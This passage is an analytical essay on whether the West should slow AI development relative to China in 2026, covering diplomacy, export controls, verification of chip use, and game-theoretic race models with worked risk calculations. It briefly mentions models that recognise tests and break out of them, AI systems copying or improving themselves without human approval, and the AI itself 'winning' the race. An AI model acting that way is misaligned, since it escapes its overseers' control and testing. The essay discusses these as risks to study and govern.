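None of these agreements slows either country down, and both sides give up very little under them. They are compatible with either game, since even countries in a prisoner's dilemma benefit from a hotline. The public statements of 2026 suggest that Trump is at least as large an obstacle to a joint slowdown as Xi.

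The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on September 29, would give Beijing little reassurance of American restraint because it does not set a slower timetable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

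### How China has responded to calls for a slowdown

China's proposals for governing AI worldwide are mainly about access and cooperation. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which called for human control of AI but opposed technological monopolies and barriers to other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Neither proposal asked the leading developers to slow down.

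When reporters asked about the American debate in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development", and that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance. The experts whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times argued more bluntly that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium were both meant to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, dismissed the talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

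The Global Times is a state-run paper, and its experts study trade and telecoms, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe about the danger. But the suspicion has some basis, since Amodei called for tighter chip controls on China along with a slowdown.

Some Chinese scientists have supported limits on AI. Yi Zeng, the Beijing safety researcher who helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei has a similar worry about models that build their successors.

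Chinese companies have said less. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined Western developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But two years later, Z.ai had not published a safety framework. All these promises and petitions predate the American proposals of 2026, so they do not show how their signatories would respond to an American slowdown.

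### Should the West go first?

In an assurance game, one side can start a joint slowdown by moving first, because the other side's best response is to slow down too. A slowdown by the leader is also more convincing than a speech, because the leader gives up money and part of its lead. Officials in Beijing who already worry about loss of control, such as those behind the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, could cite the slowdown as evidence that Americans believe their own warnings.

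If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, an American slowdown would reward China for delaying its own. Every month of American delay could bring Chinese labs up to a month closer, so Beijing would do best to welcome the slowdown, prolong the talks and keep developing AI. Cautious Chinese officials would then find it harder to argue for a deal, because China would already have American restraint without having to slow down in return.

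Rivals have responded differently to unilateral restraint in nuclear testing. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and within two months he had a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and he ended the pause after 18 months. Two cases prove little, but it may have helped Kennedy that he had already been negotiating for years and that both sides could detect atmospheric tests from a distance.

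Kennedy's pledge was also conditional, which limits the harm from misjudging the other side. The United States could slow down for three months, say what it wanted from China in return, and speed up again if China did not respond. Katzke and Futerman see conditional promises as a way to start a joint slowdown, but doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake. They put more trust in verification, which would let each side see that the other was keeping its word.

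The terms of an offer to slow down matter as much as its timing. If both countries agreed not to go beyond today's best American models, the limit would constrain American labs at once, but Chinese labs could keep advancing for the months they need to catch up. If both cut their research by the same proportion, the American lead would last longer. China therefore has reason to prefer the limit, and the United States the proportional cut, even if both sincerely want to slow down.

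### Why export controls pull both ways

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The combination makes sense for Washington because China can take less advantage of an American slowdown if it is short of chips. If controls raised the American payoff from slowing alone from 0 to 0.5 in Katzke and Futerman's table, the trust Washington needs that China will slow down too would fall from 11% to about 6%.

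The same controls make a joint slowdown less attractive to Beijing, because China would be agreeing to stay behind while its rival kept the better chips. If China's payoff from a joint slowdown fell from 10 to 3, it would need 50% trust in the United States to slow down, instead of 11%. If the payoff fell below 2, China would do better by racing no matter what the United States did. Controls would also reduce what China could gain by racing alone, which would offset some of this effect. But they make the Global Times' account of American motives much easier to believe.

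The two policies came into conflict in November, when the new rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said the curbs would test the thaw in relations. Washington could try to resolve the conflict by offering to relax some controls in return for restraint it could verify. This would give China a reason to slow down, but China could keep using the chips it had already received if the deal collapsed.

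### How could each side check the other?

A matched slowdown would need some way to count each country's advanced chips, see what large data centres use them for, and examine the models that companies keep in-house.

Inspectors counting China's chips would start from an uncertain baseline. The two latest estimates of the American compute lead, 7 to 1 and 9 to 1, imply totals for China that differ by more than a fifth, and China may hide some of its capacity. Inspectors who found 90% of a country's research chips would still slow cheating, though they would not prevent it. By the square-root rule, a secret project using the remaining tenth would run at about a third of full speed. Even if American research stopped completely, the project would need almost two years to erase a seven-month American lead, assuming it learned nothing from American models.

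Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. The problem is worst for technologies that are spread throughout the economy and have civilian and military uses that look alike. That describes AI in general, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be different. It would need enormous new data centres, which satellites can see, and a government could keep it separate from the computers its army relies on. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could supplement the satellites. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

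Their case is weaker for the slowdowns that Americans proposed in 2026. AI companies use the same kinds of chips for research and for serving customers, so if a lab moved compute from research to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example, satellite images wouldn't show the change. A compulsory 60- to 90-day wait before a lab uses its newest model for research would be even harder to verify. Somebody inside the company would have to check, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best labs, where they could learn research secrets.

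Embedded evaluators, like those now working at Anthropic, could become part of an international system if Beijing trusted their reports and Chinese labs admitted evaluators whom Washington trusted. For now, China's nearest equivalent is a set of voluntary tests by a state-backed think tank. The agreements the two governments have announced cover incident warnings and testing methods, but not chip counts or inspections. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because the two sides must agree on how to measure capability before they can agree on a limit.

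Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger barrier than technology. That is plausible for a ban on giant superintelligence projects, but a version of Amodei's speed limit that applied to both countries would also need inspection methods that neither has yet accepted.

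## Does the danger of losing the lead outweigh the time gained?

A Western slowdown would give developers more time to learn how to control powerful models, but if China does not match it, someone less careful may build the most dangerous models first. Some people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously oppose a slowdown for that reason.

### The argument that a pause would backfire

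In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues against the moratorium that campaigners wanted after GPT-4. Belrose distinguishes the pause campaigners would choose from the one governments would probably adopt. The governments' version would leave out some countries, because each country could gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. AI would keep improving in those countries, only somewhat more slowly.

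Belrose expects such a pause to do harm in three ways:

- **Worse safety research.** Researchers learn to control models by testing ideas on them, and a pause would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to study, and in Belrose's view much of their theorising from those years proved useless or misleading.
- **A sudden jump at the end.** Chips would keep improving during the pause. Once it ended, developers could use all the improvements at once, and would have little time to correct mistakes between one model and a much stronger one.
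- **A move to less careful places.** The least cautious researchers would join labs in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. Governments there would invest more to get ahead, and relations between the two groups of countries could become hostile enough for war.

The last two problems make each other worse. As other countries caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would grow, and a government that lifted it in a hurry would cause a bigger jump.

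The first objection is much weaker than it was in 2023, because researchers would now have plenty to study during a slowdown, including models that recognise tests and break out of them. The second depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Belrose assumes that computing performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which makes chips 16 times as good after a decade but only 7% better after three months and 32% better after a year. Companies would also buy more chips and save up untested ideas, so the jump when the slowdown ended would be larger than those figures. If gw is right about OpenAI's pretraining, saved-up research caused a jump of this kind in 2026 without any pause. But less would build up under a compulsory wait or a research cap than in a full stop, because some of the work could continue.

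The third objection is the one about China, and it has not aged.

Belrose also opposes a worldwide pause, because the global government needed to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. A Western slowdown needs no such government, so that danger is a reason to oppose a strict treaty but not a unilateral slowdown.

### Why permanent losses count for more than delay

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's prospects, through extinction or something like a dictatorship that never ends. Longtermists, who think the lives of people in the far future matter enormously, worry far more about such catastrophes than about reaching a good outcome late.

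If civilisation could last another million years with safe, advanced AI, a one-year delay would give up a millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Someone who counts only the next 50 years would lose up to a fiftieth of the benefit, and might want the risk to fall by as much as two percentage points in return.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that a later arrival of advanced AI is fine for future generations but could mean death for people alive today. Amodei feels this urgency because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A longtermist can share his grief and still give a few years of delay little weight overall.

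By the same reasoning, a Chinese lead would be a minor loss if it only cost American companies a decade of profits, but a serious one if Chinese developers were more likely to lose control of their models or the Chinese government could use the lead to make its rule permanent. Grace restates a similar objection by Scott Alexander, that if safety advocates slow down mainly American labs, developers elsewhere will build the decisive AI first. Humanity's survival would then depend on those developers' skill, and any future that remained would reflect their values.

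Caring about the far future therefore removes delay as a reason against slowing, but it does not settle which course carries the lower total risk.

### When slowing lowers the total risk

Four quantities decide the matter in its simplest form:

- a is the risk of permanent catastrophe if the West leads at full speed.
- b is the risk if the West slows down and still leads.
- c is the risk if China leads.
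- q is the chance that slowing hands China the lead.

At full speed the risk is a. After slowing, the West keeps the lead with probability 1 − q and loses it with probability q, so the risk is

(1 − q) × b + q × c = b + q(c − b)

Slowing helps if this is less than a. If a Chinese lead is riskier than a careful Western one (c greater than b), that means

q < (a − b) / (c − b)

The ratio is the safety gained from the extra time divided by the extra risk from losing the lead. The table shows the highest chance of losing the lead at which slowing down still breaks even, assuming a 10% risk at full speed. All the percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured these risks.

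| Risk if the West slows and leads (b) | c = 10% | c = 15% | c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 7% | 100% | 37.5% | 13% |
| 9% | 100% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 9.7% | 100% | 5.7% | 1.5% |

In the row where slowing cuts the risk from 10% to 7%, the West can accept a 37.5% chance of losing its lead if a Chinese lead would carry a 15% risk. If a Chinese lead would carry a 30% risk, the West can accept only a 13% chance. If China would be no more dangerous than a West going at full speed, slowing never raises the risk, even if the West is certain to lose its lead.

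Only the differences between the risks matter. Someone who puts them at 50%, 47% and 55% gets the same 37.5% as someone who puts them at 10%, 7% and 15%. How dangerous someone thinks AI is overall therefore does not in itself determine whether they should favor slowing down alone. Belrose's objections fit into the same formula. Worse research and a sudden jump would raise b, and if b rose above a, slowing would increase the risk even with the lead intact. Investment by rival governments would raise q, and an exodus of careless researchers would raise c.

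A mild measure reduces risk only slightly, so it can justify only a small chance of losing the lead. In the bottom row, a measure that cuts the risk by 0.3 percentage points is a mistake if it brings more than a 5.7% chance of a Chinese lead that carries a 15% risk. But mild measures also shorten the lead only slightly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks America's computing advantage would let it keep its lead even through a real slowdown, and Scott Alexander thinks the effect of present safety rules on the race is too small for anyone to tell its direction.

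For longer slowdowns, people disagree most about how much danger would remain if the West slowed down and kept its lead. Amodei believes that a year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years. On his view, a short slowdown would reduce the danger only slightly, and a long one without a deal would almost certainly lose the lead. If that loss were certain, slowing alone for that long would help only if China were a safer leader than a racing West.

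The formula also assumes that the West is sure to lead if it does not slow down. It might not be, since China could steal a model's weights or simply overtake. If q₀ is the chance of losing the lead at full speed, the condition becomes

q < ((a − b) + q₀(c − a)) / (c − b)

If the risk is 10% when the West leads while racing, 7% when it leads after slowing, and 15% when it loses the lead, the West could accept up to a 37.5% chance of losing the lead after slowing, assuming it would certainly keep the lead by racing. If racing itself carries a 10% chance of losing the lead, that limit rises to 43.75%. Critics who count the ways a slowdown might lose America its lead should therefore subtract the ways it might lose the lead while racing.

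### Counting a lasting dictatorship

So far c could stand for loss of control alone. People who fear a Chinese lead often fear something else, that it would let an authoritarian government rule permanently. Anthropic wants democracies to lead partly for this reason.

Let t be the chance that a Chinese lead brings lasting authoritarian rule if no one loses control of the AI, and w how bad such rule would be compared with extinction, from 0 to 1. If k is the risk of losing control under Chinese leadership, then

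c = k + (1 − k) × t × w

Suppose that Chinese developers are as likely to lose control as a racing West, at 10%, and that t is 20%. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction would put c at 28%. With a still at 10% and b at 7%, the acceptable chance of losing the lead then falls from 100% to about 14%. If dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, c is 19% and the limit is 25%. If it is a tenth as bad, the limit is about 62%. Two people can therefore agree on every technical question and still disagree about slowing down, because only one of them thinks life under a permanent dictatorship would be nearly worthless.

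For consistency, the Western risks should also include misrule, since a Western government or company could use very powerful AI to entrench itself. If the chance of that is 5% and it would be as bad as extinction, a rises to 14.5% and b to 11.65%, and the limit rises from about 14% to 17%. The change is modest because, in this example, lasting dictatorship is still four times as likely under a Chinese lead.

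Grace doubts that foreign values would matter so much, because humans of any country, given vast intelligence to help them, might have a similar chance of building a good world. She imagines her friends replying that the other side might lock in its present, badly thought-out values before it had learned better. That worry applies even if Chinese people want similar things to Westerners in the long run, because it depends only on their government acting early and irreversibly.

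Neither government may end up in charge. In an ordinary arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, points out that the winner here may be the AI itself. The more likely that is, the less it matters which country built the AI, and the closer c comes to a.

### Is racing the best reply to a racing rival?

Grace's broader answer to the objection is that an AI race may not reward racing at all. She imagines two players who each own ten units of value. Building an AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything. With that chance at 50%, the average results for the row player and then the column player are:

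| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player's best choice depends on p, the chance of destruction. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p, which beats holding back only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until p reaches 90%. Below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game is an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

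Longtermists would object that extinction is much worse than losing one's possessions to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%. The 90% figure stays the same, though, because in this game the world runs the same risk whether one player builds or both do, so holding back while the rival builds does not reduce that risk. Giving extinction more weight greatly strengthens the case for a joint slowdown, but it helps the case for a unilateral one only if Western restraint makes the rival's AI safer or less likely.

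In Grace's more elaborate model, each player divides its effort between capability and safety, and some of its safety work also protects the other player's AI. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed. A player who does the same has an even chance of winning, while one who puts everything into safety is sure to lose, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival's AI. Even if the AI is safe, a victorious rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome.

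The best choice in Grace's model is to put everything into safety. In a simplified calculation, if both players race, the AI goes wrong 14% of the time, and the rival's mistakes bring the total chance of a poor outcome to about 16%. If one player works only on safety, the AI goes wrong 7% of the time and the total is about 12%, even though the rival always wins. In this calculation, racing is better only if less than about a sixth of the safety work carries over.

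Grace admits that her models are flawed, and claims only that the answer is much less obvious than people assume. Her example does illustrate something the break-even condition doesn't show, which is that safety work done during a slowdown can lower c as well as b. If it cut the risk under a Chinese lead from 15% to 12%, the acceptable chance of losing the lead would rise from 37.5% to 60%. Amodei hopes for the same effect among companies when he argues that competitors can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. Chinese labs certainly read American research, but it is less certain that they would use scarce chips on its safety methods. A slowdown whose results stayed secret would not lower c.

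### How a close race could make both sides careless

The break-even condition also assumes that b is fixed, but the West might take more risks with a two-month lead after a slowdown than with a seven-month lead. If the smaller lead raised b from 7% to 9% and c stayed at 15%, the acceptable chance of losing the lead would fall from 37.5% to 16.7%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works as follows:

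1. Several teams, n in all, race to build the first powerful AI.
2. Each team has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Every value is equally likely.
3. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
4. The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
5. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
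6. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

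s = µ / (en)

In this model, n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much skill matters to winning relative to skipping precautions. If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as µ grows, because skipping precautions then does less to help a team win.

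The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures show how the risk changes with enmity and the number of teams, but they are not forecasts. Halving enmity between two teams lowers the risk in every column. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. For example, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

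More surprisingly, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

The case with full knowledge shows most directly what a lead is worth. Suppose that the strongest team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It stops trying to win once the second figure is at least as large as the first, and the leader can therefore afford a safety level of

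s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster, and one who is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk. Halving enmity makes up exactly for halving the lead.

At full enmity, the leader uses its entire lead for safety, which resembles Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead. So in this model, a sensible leader slows down to take precautions. The harm comes from losing some of the lead without becoming any safer, for instance when a lab delays its research but does no extra alignment work.

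### What later models change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that public knowledge of states' capabilities is generally less risky than private knowledge, which softens the earlier warning about information. States that learn about each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. A few months' lead would have that effect during an intelligence explosion, but much less so if AI improved steadily.

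According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk. Headlines in July could encourage this mistake, because they announced that China had caught up when careful tests still put Kimi K3 months behind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, challenges the idea that a narrower gap is always more dangerous. It models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Waiting is safer because a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster, but the other state may win first. As in the older model, a disaster is worse for both states than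 losing.

How the gap affects the risk depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is:

- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance, the laggard waits. The risk rises if it catches up, because both states then have a reason to deploy.
- If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles on something it barely understands. The risk falls if it catches up, because it can then compete with a version that it understands better.

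The dangerous laggard is thus one that is behind but still has a chance. China in 2026 is behind by months and has capable models, so it could fit that description if its leaders thought an American victory would be disastrous for them. There is little sign that they do, since Chinese plans treat AI as an economic tool. If enmity is moderate, the model supports preserving the lead. If relations worsened, it would imply that a modest American lead is more dangerous than either parity or a much longer lead. Stafford and colleagues do not recommend deliberately adjusting the gap, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

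They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back while it is behind, and above 20% the leader does too. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore encourage enough extra deployment to raise the overall danger. Larger improvements do not have this problem. A few months of safety work during a slowdown might similarly reduce the danger by less than researchers expect if companies respond by giving their agents more freedom.

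A leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. Distillation weakens America's bargaining position because it already gives Chinese labs some of the knowledge America could offer.

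### Two countries with several labs each

None of these models describes the present race well. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI settles everything. That may hold for an intelligence explosion, but AI companies now release a better model every few months and learn from each other's failures. Armstrong and colleagues also draw every team's capability from the same range, but American labs have far more chips than Chinese ones. Finally, they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is a fair approximation for loss of control, where the strongest systems are the most dangerous, but a weaker open model can still help a terrorist.

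The model by Stafford and colleagues does better on two of these points, since its race runs over many periods and either state can cause a disaster. But it assumes that the states learn independently and at the same fixed rate. If Chinese labs learn partly from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Neither model allows for this.

In the real race, each side knows only part of what the other's models can do, because both can test released models but each company's strongest internal models stay hidden. Enmity is hardest to judge. A company competing for customers may hate losing to a neighbour but would surely prefer that to a catastrophe. The governments may feel more strongly about each other than the companies do.

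The number of teams matters most for a slowdown confined to the West. In the case with full knowledge, the leader has to consider every rival, so the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity, which may be American, limits how much safety work the leader can do. Suppose complete safety would take a lab 12 months of extra work. A second American lab is two months behind, with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese lab is seven months behind, with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader to four months of safety work (2 ÷ 0.5), while the Chinese one would allow seven (7 ÷ 1).

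A law that slowed all the American labs together would remove the tighter limit on the leading lab's time for safety work, which is its lead over its nearest American rival. Even if the slowdown wasted two months of the lead over China, the leading lab could spend five months on safety instead of four. If it wasted more than three months, the lab would have less time for safety than it would without the law.
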